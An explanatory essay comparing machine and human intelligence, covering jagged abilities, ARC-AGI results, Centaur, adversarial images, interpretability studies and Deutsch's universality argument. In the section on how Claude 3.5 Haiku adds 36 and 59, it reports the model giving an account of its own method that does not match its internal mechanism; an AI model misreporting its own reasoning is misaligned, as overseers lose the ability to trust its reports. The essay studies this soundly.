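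The example also shows how a strong general factor can coexist with odd weaknesses. A correlation does not depend on the average score on each test. Even if every model is bad at something people find easy, the correlations can stay high as long as the better models are a little less bad at it.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. But people and models had trouble with different things. In the box search, people did worse when they had to remember their earlier moves, averaging 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.98 when they had a record of them. The models always had this record but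 struggled to use the information in front of them. Several scored almost nothing on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image. In one comparison, adding a text description to the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

The researchers then compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and for models. The median correlation between pairs of people was 0.79. GPT-5's correlation with people was 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.79, but those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. The human group had only 11 members, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the strongest of the ten models. Models may come to share more human difficulties as they improve, but two models are too few to show this.

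### Jaggedness

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this unevenness "jagged intelligence", which has become its usual name. The best models of the time could solve complex mathematical problems and yet claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. "Jagged" describes a machine's abilities relative to ours, and people would look jagged too if the machine were the standard.

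In a later example, models are asked whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away to get a car fixed. They have recommended walking because the distance is so short. A child who knows what a repair shop is for would see that walking leaves the car at home.

Asking a current model this question once will not show whether it still has the weakness. People post famous questions online with their answers, so later models may learn the answer without getting better at noticing what a trip is for. A single reply is also unreliable. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same easy image version of the box search three times, its score averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. A fair test would ask about many new errands more than once each, including some where the traveller has to bring the object along and some where walking is the right answer. Models that did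 as well as people on this test would no longer have the weakness.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Suppose a developer finds the failure with the repair shop and trains the next model on thousands of similar errands. The new model gets them right, but has it become more intelligent? The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because a developer can raise it almost without limit by adding training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

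His formula is more elaborate, but its core is a ratio. For each task, a system gets more credit the further the task is from anything it has met before, and less the more it relied on built-in knowledge and experience. The formula averages this credit over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by how much skill at it is worth, so the problem of choosing weights remains. It also explains why a language model's high exam scores can leave people unimpressed, since the model has read far more than any student ever will.

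Dividing by built-in knowledge is also difficult. People are born with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network starts from random weights. Someone who counts training on text as the machine's equivalent of evolution will rate its learning much higher than someone who counts it all as study. Chollet addressed this by designing puzzles that need only basic knowledge nearly all people have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. This test is now called ARC-AGI-1.

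In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a very different successor made up of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. A system that wins but takes more actions than people do earns only part of the credit.

People can solve all of the games. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

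That last score came from the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes information between the game and the model, so it is the one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the same weights and a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the context window. Astra apparently fell short of a perfect score on the standard harness largely because it had trouble keeping track of a long game, which a better harness could help it do.

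It is less clear how far this counts as progress in Chollet's sense. The games in the test are not public, so a model cannot simply have memorised them. But the score counts only the actions a model takes during a game, not its earlier experience. Training a model on thousands of similar games would raise its score and also increase the denominator in Chollet's ratio. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that models now learn unfamiliar games far better than they did in the spring, but not how much training that took.

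### Are the gaps closing or moving?

On any fixed test, the gap between human and machine scores has tended to close, and on ARC-AGI-3 most of it closed within six months. But a gap can appear again on a new test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at the puzzles hardly transferred to the games, though a person who is good at one would probably cope with the other.

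We should also expect to hear about new gaps whether or not machines are catching up overall. Researchers looking for a useful benchmark want one that current models fail, and Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models score poorly attract more attention. If models lagged behind people at a thousand simple tasks one year and at ten the next, a determined researcher could still build an excellent benchmark from the ten. The number of striking failures reported is therefore weak evidence of how many remain.

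A better measure would fix the method of choosing tasks before anyone knew how the models would perform. Researchers could, for instance, draw everyday problems at random from many people's lives, keep them secret, and record each new model's score on its first attempt. If the gaps are closing, these first-attempt scores should rise from one fresh set of problems to the next. If developers are only fixing the weaknesses they know about, scores on old problems will rise while first-attempt scores on new ones lag.

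## Do machines reach their answers the way people do?

Two systems can get the same results in different ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence inwardly familiar when it works by the same mechanisms as ours, and they treat this familiarity as a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. How familiar a system is depends on what shortcuts it takes, how much it does in parallel, how it checks itself for errors and what habits it has learned. A machine could resemble people in some of these respects and not in others.

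Linguists and psychologists also distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they did not know it still existed. Many later researchers think that the infants do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student memorises a worked problem without understanding it. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when a machine's strange failures reflect a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

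A machine can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic but works nothing like a person, so evidence that a machine uses an odd method does not show that it lacks the ability.

### A model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new weights on 160 experiments rewritten as text, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In some of these experiments, participants repeatedly choose between options with unknown payouts.

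The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty, −ln p, was 0.44 for each of these participants' choices, so it typically gave about a 64% probability to what the person did. The original Llama gave about 56%, and specialised psychological models, each designed for one kind of experiment, gave about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

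Centaur still beat the specialised model, by about 60% to 54%, when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a treasure-hunting game from its training data. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training, it assigned a probability of about 19% to people's actual answers, compared with Llama's 15%. Its internal activity also became better at predicting people's brain activity, although the training used no brain data.

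Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but deny that it explains thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanisms. The paper also points out that the same approach could fit data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not, unless one first argues that thinking requires only the right behaviour.

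Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur was specifically human-like. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and people in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict. But Centaur was trained on human choices, so we would expect this result whatever its mechanism.

Response times illustrate the critics' point. People take longer over choices they are unsure about. A statistical model using the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Yet Centaur spends roughly the same amount of computation on every token, easy or hard, so it can predict that a person will hesitate without doing anything similar itself.

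The original Llama, without any training on these experiments, scored within about a percentage point of the specialised models. Text written by people evidently contains a lot of information about how they choose, and a network can extract that information without necessarily choosing the same way.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. Inputs the network treats as similar lie close together. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their arrangements of points converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when one network trains on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is true, and if whatever drives this convergence also acts on brains, people and machines might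 represent the world similarly despite being made of different materials.

A later test supports a weaker version of the convergence claim. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reports that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size. After the correction, the evidence for overall convergence was much weaker, but the networks still matched on which items were close neighbours. For example, two networks might both place "violin" next to "cello" but differ on whether musical instruments as a group lie nearer to tools or to toys.

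Even strong convergence between networks would not show that they had converged with people. And if networks and people did share a representation, they could still reach their answers by different processes, just as two drivers with the same map can take different routes.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model resembles the human brain in its overall organisation. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and broadcasts a small amount of information to all of them, and the person can then report that information. Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in the model that make particular words more likely later in its output. Pierucci and colleagues write that these patterns form a distinct part of the model's activity, called J-space, which acts as a kind of global workspace.

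Models, like people, seem able to put some of their internal contents into words and not others. However, the method selects patterns by their effect on words, so it was bound to find contents that models can put into words. The comparison with the brain depends on whether many other processes, such as planning, can also use those contents.

### Images that fool only machines

Adversarial images are the classic evidence that machines recognize images differently from people. To make one, a researcher starts with a photograph that a network labels correctly, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the output, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to push the output towards a wrong answer. The new picture looks the same to a person, but the network may now label a strawberry as a toy poodle.

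Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such networks had not learned the true concepts and had built only a "Potemkin village". In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation. They made tiny changes to pictures of dogs, for instance, until a network labelled them as cats, then trained a new network on these pictures, labelled "cat". A person would have judged nearly all the labels in the new training set wrong. Yet the new network did far better than chance at recognising ordinary photographs. The changes must therefore have contained real information about how cats look in photographs that people do not notice.

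On this reading, the network is competent with ordinary pictures but relies partly on features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this reading and compare adversarial images to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence.

The images also complicate the argument from convergence. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately, so networks can converge on features that people do not use.

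### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and mapped how these components affected one another. They then suppressed or changed the corresponding activity in the original network to check that its output changed as the map predicted.

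The model uses two paths at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It adds roughly 36 to roughly 60 and gets a number somewhere near 92.
- The other path looks only at the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- Later parts of the network combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

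This method is sound because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate off by less than 5 leads to the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, and the model's training text must have contained many descriptions of it. The model learned to add by getting sums right and learned to explain addition from human explanations, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match the way it adds.

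People's reports about their own thinking are unreliable too. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the physicist Janna Levin says she cannot tell how she constructs a sentence as she speaks. A machine's false explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence that it differs from us. The two paths are better evidence of a difference, although people also estimate and check last digits when they add in their heads. A model that writes out its working can also do column addition, so a single model may add in more than one way.

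### Right answers from unintended rules

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have studied whether models solve abstract puzzles by the rule the designer had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle concerns a basic concept, such as inside and outside. People saw coloured grids, and in the main test the models got the same grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Both people and models had to give the answer and state the rule.

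OpenAI's o3 answered up to 77% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

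The difference between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of these rules were wrong or unintended, which is unlikely, the share of such rules behind people's correct answers would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. Nobody has tested people on the grids of digits, and they might also be tempted to use the digits.

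The stated rules are also imperfect evidence of how the models reached their answers. The rules agreed with the answers in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but an explanation can fit an answer without describing how the model reached it, as Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 does.

When the models were given the puzzles as images instead of digits, their scores understated their competence. With tools for running code, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the right rule but failed to read or reproduce the grid.

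In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models can use a puzzle's rule for anything besides solving the puzzle. Each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. Five leading models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

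Some of this drop is just arithmetic, since a solver with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. The more telling result is that models often gave answers that contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. A person who understood the rule would presumably do this less often, but the study did not give people the five tests.

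A third set of results suggests that models often grasp a rule only partly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the freely downloadable models they tested, got 63% of the grids right. It would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles if it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, and in about 1% if it had a 63% chance on every grid. No model solved all ten grids in more than 24% of the puzzles.

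Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that it clustered more by the operation a puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts such as inside and outside. These models do seem to form general categories that people can recognise, but not mainly the ones the designers built the puzzles around.

### Borrowing methods from research on infants and animals

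In the same August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's podcast, Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals. Those psychologists also have to work out how a mind unlike an adult human's works, and they have had about a century of practice at avoiding false conclusions.

Mitchell's best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face, or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been responding to tiny, unconscious changes in people's expressions. Mitchell describes a similar case in AI, where a system answered questions about scientific diagrams well even after researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

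Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* uses a dispute in infant research to show how long it can take to settle such questions. A 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the preference vanished. The original team disputed this result, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too few such exchanges. She asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations, vary the problems, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study failures.

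In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she called it a fallacy to assume that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general intelligence, since progress at chess may not be progress towards common sense. She also warned that calling a program's processing of text "reading" may lead us to assume, without checking, that it resembles human reading.

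Researchers need to be just as sceptical about the human side. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation". Researchers could make this mistake with the five extra puzzle tests, which lack human scores. They could also wrongly assume that the human way of doing a task is the only one. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. They found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for a visual reasoning task that earlier researchers thought required them.

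### What "alien" can mean

Mitchell calls AI an alien kind of intelligence because it learns and reasons so differently from people. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish other ways the word is used. A system may have alien capabilities, greatly exceeding people at some things but not others. It may have alien goals, which people did not intend but could still describe. Or it may produce alien ideas, which people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. They are interested in a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

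The addition method is not alien in this stronger sense, because anyone can follow it. The features in adversarial images are better candidates. Researchers can locate these features and measure their effects, but may be unable to say what they represent.

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such distinctions are possible. We could number all finite descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. But if a system has infinitely many possible internal states, no numbered list can include every way of dividing those states into two groups, so there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. This is equally true of a brain, or even a swinging pendulum, if we treat it as having infinitely many states, so the argument does not show that language models are any stranger than people.

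Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use such distinctions. They propose to find a pattern of activity, change it and measure the effect on behaviour without first interpreting the pattern. This could show that an unexplained pattern affects behaviour. It would be much harder to show that no human concept could ever explain the pattern, since somebody might find a good description later.

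### When does a difference in method matter?

Two methods that give the same answers under ordinary conditions can give different answers when conditions change, because they depend on different things. The difference between methods can therefore matter even to someone who needs only the answers. For example, if someone swapped the digits that stand for red and blue in the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, the intended rule would still pick out the same objects, but Gemini's rule could pick out different ones.

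Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested this sort of change with letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt. They also gave people and models these puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. If m came after s in the new order, the answer would be pqrm. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did much worse. The researchers who had first reported GPT-3's success at analogies replied that the models had trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, not with analogy itself, and that GPT-4 did well when it could run code. If so, this was a failure of performance, not competence. Either way, the models' scores on the ordinary puzzles were a poor guide to their scores on the altered ones.

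These models are old, and current ones may well handle a rearranged alphabet. But the newer results from *PotARCin* show the same general pattern. Models that do well at the usual task do much worse when they have to use the rule differently.

A machine that uses a different method from people is not necessarily more fragile. A calculator doesn't make the carrying errors that distracted people make, and a network may be immune to an optical illusion that fools every human observer. But the difference does make a machine's failures harder to foresee. We usually judge what other people can do from the little we have seen them do. For instance, we assume that someone who can explain a rule can also recognise an example of it. This works because other people's minds are built much like our own, and it is much less reliable for a machine that reached the same answer in another way.

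## Could a machine surpass people in anything except speed and memory?

Even if a machine reached its answers in a way no person would, people might still be able to reach and understand the same answers. The physicist David Deutsch thinks they always could. In his view, the human mind is universal in that it can run any program and create any explanation. If he is right, a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could catch up by using the same technology.

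### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019) put the core of the argument in one paragraph of *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He went through it more slowly in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has four premises.

- Brains compute. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues that a computer could in principle imitate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. An artificial mind must therefore be possible.
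- A brain can run any program. Brains are universal in Turing's sense, so their hardware limits what people can think only through its speed and its memory.
- People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch regards this as a continuation of writing and tallying.
- People can create explanations without limit. Given enough time and memory, a person could understand whatever any other mind can.

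It follows that no machine could ever be to people as people are to insects.

Deutsch answers the objection that some abilities, such as mathematical insight or love, may need a special part of the brain. He replies that any such part affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. Someone born without the part could have the device fitted.

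The premises about computing do not show that people could come to understand whatever a superior machine understands. Deutsch thinks that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. That would create a new person inside an ape's skull, but it would not show that apes can learn physics. Similarly, if a human brain could run a superior machine's program, that would show only that such a mind could exist in a human skull. To conclude that people could share the machine's understanding, Deutsch needs the premise about explanations, which the theory of computation does not prove.

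He defends it by asking for a reason to believe the opposite. He admits that no experiment could refute his view, but argues that a claim that something is impossible needs an explanation. Without one, he thinks it is no better than the theory that a robot replaced his interviewer a minute ago. He accepts limits that come with an argument, such as the existence of mathematical propositions that nobody can prove or disprove. He says that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could name it and study its properties. They would lose some power to predict but could still understand the laws.

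### Could some truths be beyond people?

In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2014) argues against the idea in his title. He suspects that some aspects of reality would take "some post-human intellect" to comprehend, just as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. Responding to the objection that there is no limit to what is computable, he says that computing something is different from grasping it. Anyone who has learnt coordinate geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody can picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, from the short algorithm that draws it.

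The Mandelbrot set does not help Rees's case much. People fail to picture it because they cannot do enough arithmetic in their heads or remember the results, which are limits of speed and memory. With computers to draw it, mathematicians now understand a good deal about it. Rees's other example arguably favours Deutsch. Rees points out that a computer able to track every atom in a breaking wave would not give scientists the understanding they want, which comes from concepts such as turbulence. People invented those concepts, which let them handle a problem far too big for them to work through atom by atom.

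The comparison with apes is harder to answer. Apes do not know that geometry exists, so it does not puzzle them. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, suggests that people may likewise be unaware of important phenomena. If so, the many things people have explained are weak evidence for Deutsch's view, because people could have explained just as many even if there were far more that they will never notice.

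Deutsch would say that apes cannot create explanations at all, so they differ from people in kind rather than degree. That answer works only if there is no ability above the human one, which is the point in dispute. Rees gives a reason to expect a limit to human understanding, since human brains evolved to cope with everyday life on the African savannah. But he also marvels that they can make sense of atoms and the cosmos, for which evolution did not prepare them.

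Deutsch could accept Rees's suggestion that some truths may be too complex for "unaided" human brains. They disagree about whether anything would remain out of reach after people had added all the speed and memory they wanted.

### Why Deutsch thinks chatbots differ in kind

Deutsch also holds that universality arrives in a jump, and his examples in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) include number systems and computers. Logic gates, the components that computers use to combine 0s and 1s, illustrate the idea most precisely. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. In a circuit made only of these gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, so no such circuit can act as a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Adding more AND and OR gates doesn't remove this limit, but adding NOT gates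 allows circuits to compute every possible function of a fixed number of 0s and 1s.

Deutsch thinks a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to create explanations, so it would differ from people only in degree, and he would call it a person. He thinks chatbots and all other existing programs lack this ability, so they differ from people in kind. In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch (2012) wrote that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". A summary of one of his talks, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI.

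He calls AI and AGI opposites because of how programmers improve AI. He says every advance in computer chess since Turing designed a chess program in 1948 has come from restricting the program more tightly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI, by contrast, could decide to lose, play for an amusing position or invent another game. Similarly, he says a program that imitates a person well enough to keep a judge unsure for longer need not be any closer to being a person.

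Deutsch has in mind a difference of design, like the pocket calculator's inability to play chess. The right program would remove the difference, but scaling up the existing design would not.

Deutsch's chess example is a poor guide to language models, which learn from almost every kind of text and can use the same weights to write a poem or check a proof. He published it in 2019, before chatbots could do such things.

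The other problem comes from Deutsch's own account of human evolution. He believes that creativity evolved because it helped our ancestors copy one another's complicated behaviour, and that for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone used it to innovate. If that is right, evolutionary pressure towards better imitation once produced minds that could create any explanation. Deutsch would point out that this imitation required understanding. A person copying someone who cut a groove in wood had to guess what the groove was for, whereas apes copy simple actions by inborn tricks. But predicting human text may also be easier for a system that can work out what the writer was trying to explain. We cannot tell from the training goal alone whether a network has learned to do that.

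In *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, The Decoder reports that Sam Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He puts great weight on the choice of problem because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not carrying them out. Yet many doctoral students solve a problem that a supervisor gave them, and nobody concludes that they cannot create explanations. The students do make their own choices elsewhere in their lives, but those choices are evidence of independence more than of the ability to explain.

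### Finite brains and programs run by hand

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses universality in theory with performance in practice, and that no physical system has the unlimited memory that true universality requires. Deutsch makes the same qualification whenever he adds "apart from speed and memory". The objection therefore succeeds only if people cannot remove those limits, and Patel told Deutsch he doubted anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

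The essay also argues that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence rather than preserve the human one. Suppose a woman keeps up with a very fast machine by connecting her brain to a computer that carries out 999 of every 1,000 steps in her thinking. It would be odd to take this as proof that humans can match machines. Deutsch could accept the result, because he counts anything that creates explanations as a person, whatever it is made of. But his claim then has little bearing on people as they are now. We also can't infer from universality whether the technology for extending brains would be ready by the time a faster machine was.

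People can also run a program without augmentation, by following its instructions with pencil and paper. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly two steps of arithmetic per weight to produce one token. Someone doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years per token. Given enough time, a person who knew no Finnish could produce a good Finnish essay this way without knowing what it was about. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case to argue that computers do not understand language. This case shows that a person can carry out every step of a machine's reasoning without grasping the machine's ideas, if it has any.

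Deutsch can accept this. He thinks people understand something by guessing at an explanation and criticising their guesses, which is quite different from following instructions. So in this case, as in the case of the ape with a human mind, the answer depends on whether people can create any explanation.

### Tasks that would take too long

Deutsch concedes that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would take about two years to check them all for 20 cities. For 30 cities it would take 140 trillion years, roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe.

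Deutsch treats such cases as limits of speed and memory, which he distinguishes from limits on what anyone can compute in principle. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the efficiency of a computation is itself philosophically important. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, the number of steps doubles each time n grows by one, and a machine a billion times faster can only handle an n about 30 larger in the same time. Such a method exists in principle but is impractical for large n.

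A program could hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table that covered every possible conversation. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 strings of 1,000 characters, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. The Kurzweil Library's *How computational complexity will revolutionize philosophy* describes how Aaronson would use this to improve the case against machine minds. A sceptic could argue that a machine would need impossible resources to do what people do, rather than that it could never do it. That argument would fail if another program could do the same with far fewer resources, and language models show that this is possible, at least for conversation.

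Exponential growth in the computation a problem requires does not by itself give machines an advantage over people, because it makes large problems infeasible for both. But finding a program may be much harder than running it, which is a difficulty for Deutsch. Aaronson included the mathematician Gil Kalai's point that an efficient program able to pass the Turing test could exist and still be intractable to find. Similarly, a person might understand a theory once someone presented it, yet have no realistic chance of thinking of it. People and machines could then have the same limits in principle, while machines kept discovering things that people would never have reached alone.

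### If people are universal, why do they differ so much?

Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, which means they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing, if everyone can create any explanation.

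Deutsch answered yes, with the right knowledge and interests. Brain damage can prevent someone from reading a licence, but he thinks a fifth of the population is far too many for that to be the cause. He compared such people with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and so learned languages they had never meant to. He said that people who cannot read a licence in effect live in a different culture, and would have to learn much more than a language to join the one that produces physicists.

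Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which is close to the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share, perhaps in their appearance, and that this treatment might determine IQ. Patel objected that adoptive parents in different homes would all have to react the same way to a trait no researcher has identified. Patel's argument was stronger, because Deutsch showed that another explanation is possible but gave no evidence for it.

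The twin studies do not refute the premise about explanations. Deutsch allows that a mind's starting program may come from its genes, provided the person can change it later. Two people could differ all their lives in how fast they learn and still be able to grasp the same ideas. The studies do cast doubt on Brett Hall's stronger view, described in the podcast *Universality and IQ*, that universality makes everyone equally intelligent. They also show how little universality guarantees in practice, since someone who needs two hundred years to learn what another person learns in ten weeks will die before learning it.

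Patel wrote in 2022 that the theory fails partly because it cannot explain why some animals are smart. In the interview he described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen anyone do so. This looks like a small amount of creativity, and if creativity comes in small amounts, there may have been no jump. Deutsch attributed the cat's behavior to its genes, which he said contain a very sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar places. He added that cats cannot tell stories, and that storytelling is creative in the way that explaining is. But someone could use this reply to dismiss almost any success by an animal or a machine as the work of a clever program.

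### What would a higher quality of mind be?

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *Einstein Years* (2022) discusses Aaronson's example of a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

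Deutsch can easily accept the first two, since they add only speed, memory and numbers, but he has to deny that quality adds anything more. Bostrom's evidence that it does comes partly from animals, whose minds do not seem to be merely slower than ours, and partly from otherwise capable people who lack one specific ability, such as recognising a tune. Ordinary abilities therefore seem to depend on specialised circuits as well as general brainpower, and there could be useful circuits that no human has. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's remark that many animals and machines already exceed people in narrow domains, as bats do with sonar. Deutsch's answer about special brain parts applies here too, because a computer could do the work of a missing circuit. People never evolved a bat's sonar, for example, but they worked out how it functions and built their own.

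Bostrom claims that any one of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually invent the technology to create the other two, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things. He adds that this is true even of present-day people, if they can build any form of superintelligence. This is close to Deutsch's view, but Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could directly solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice.

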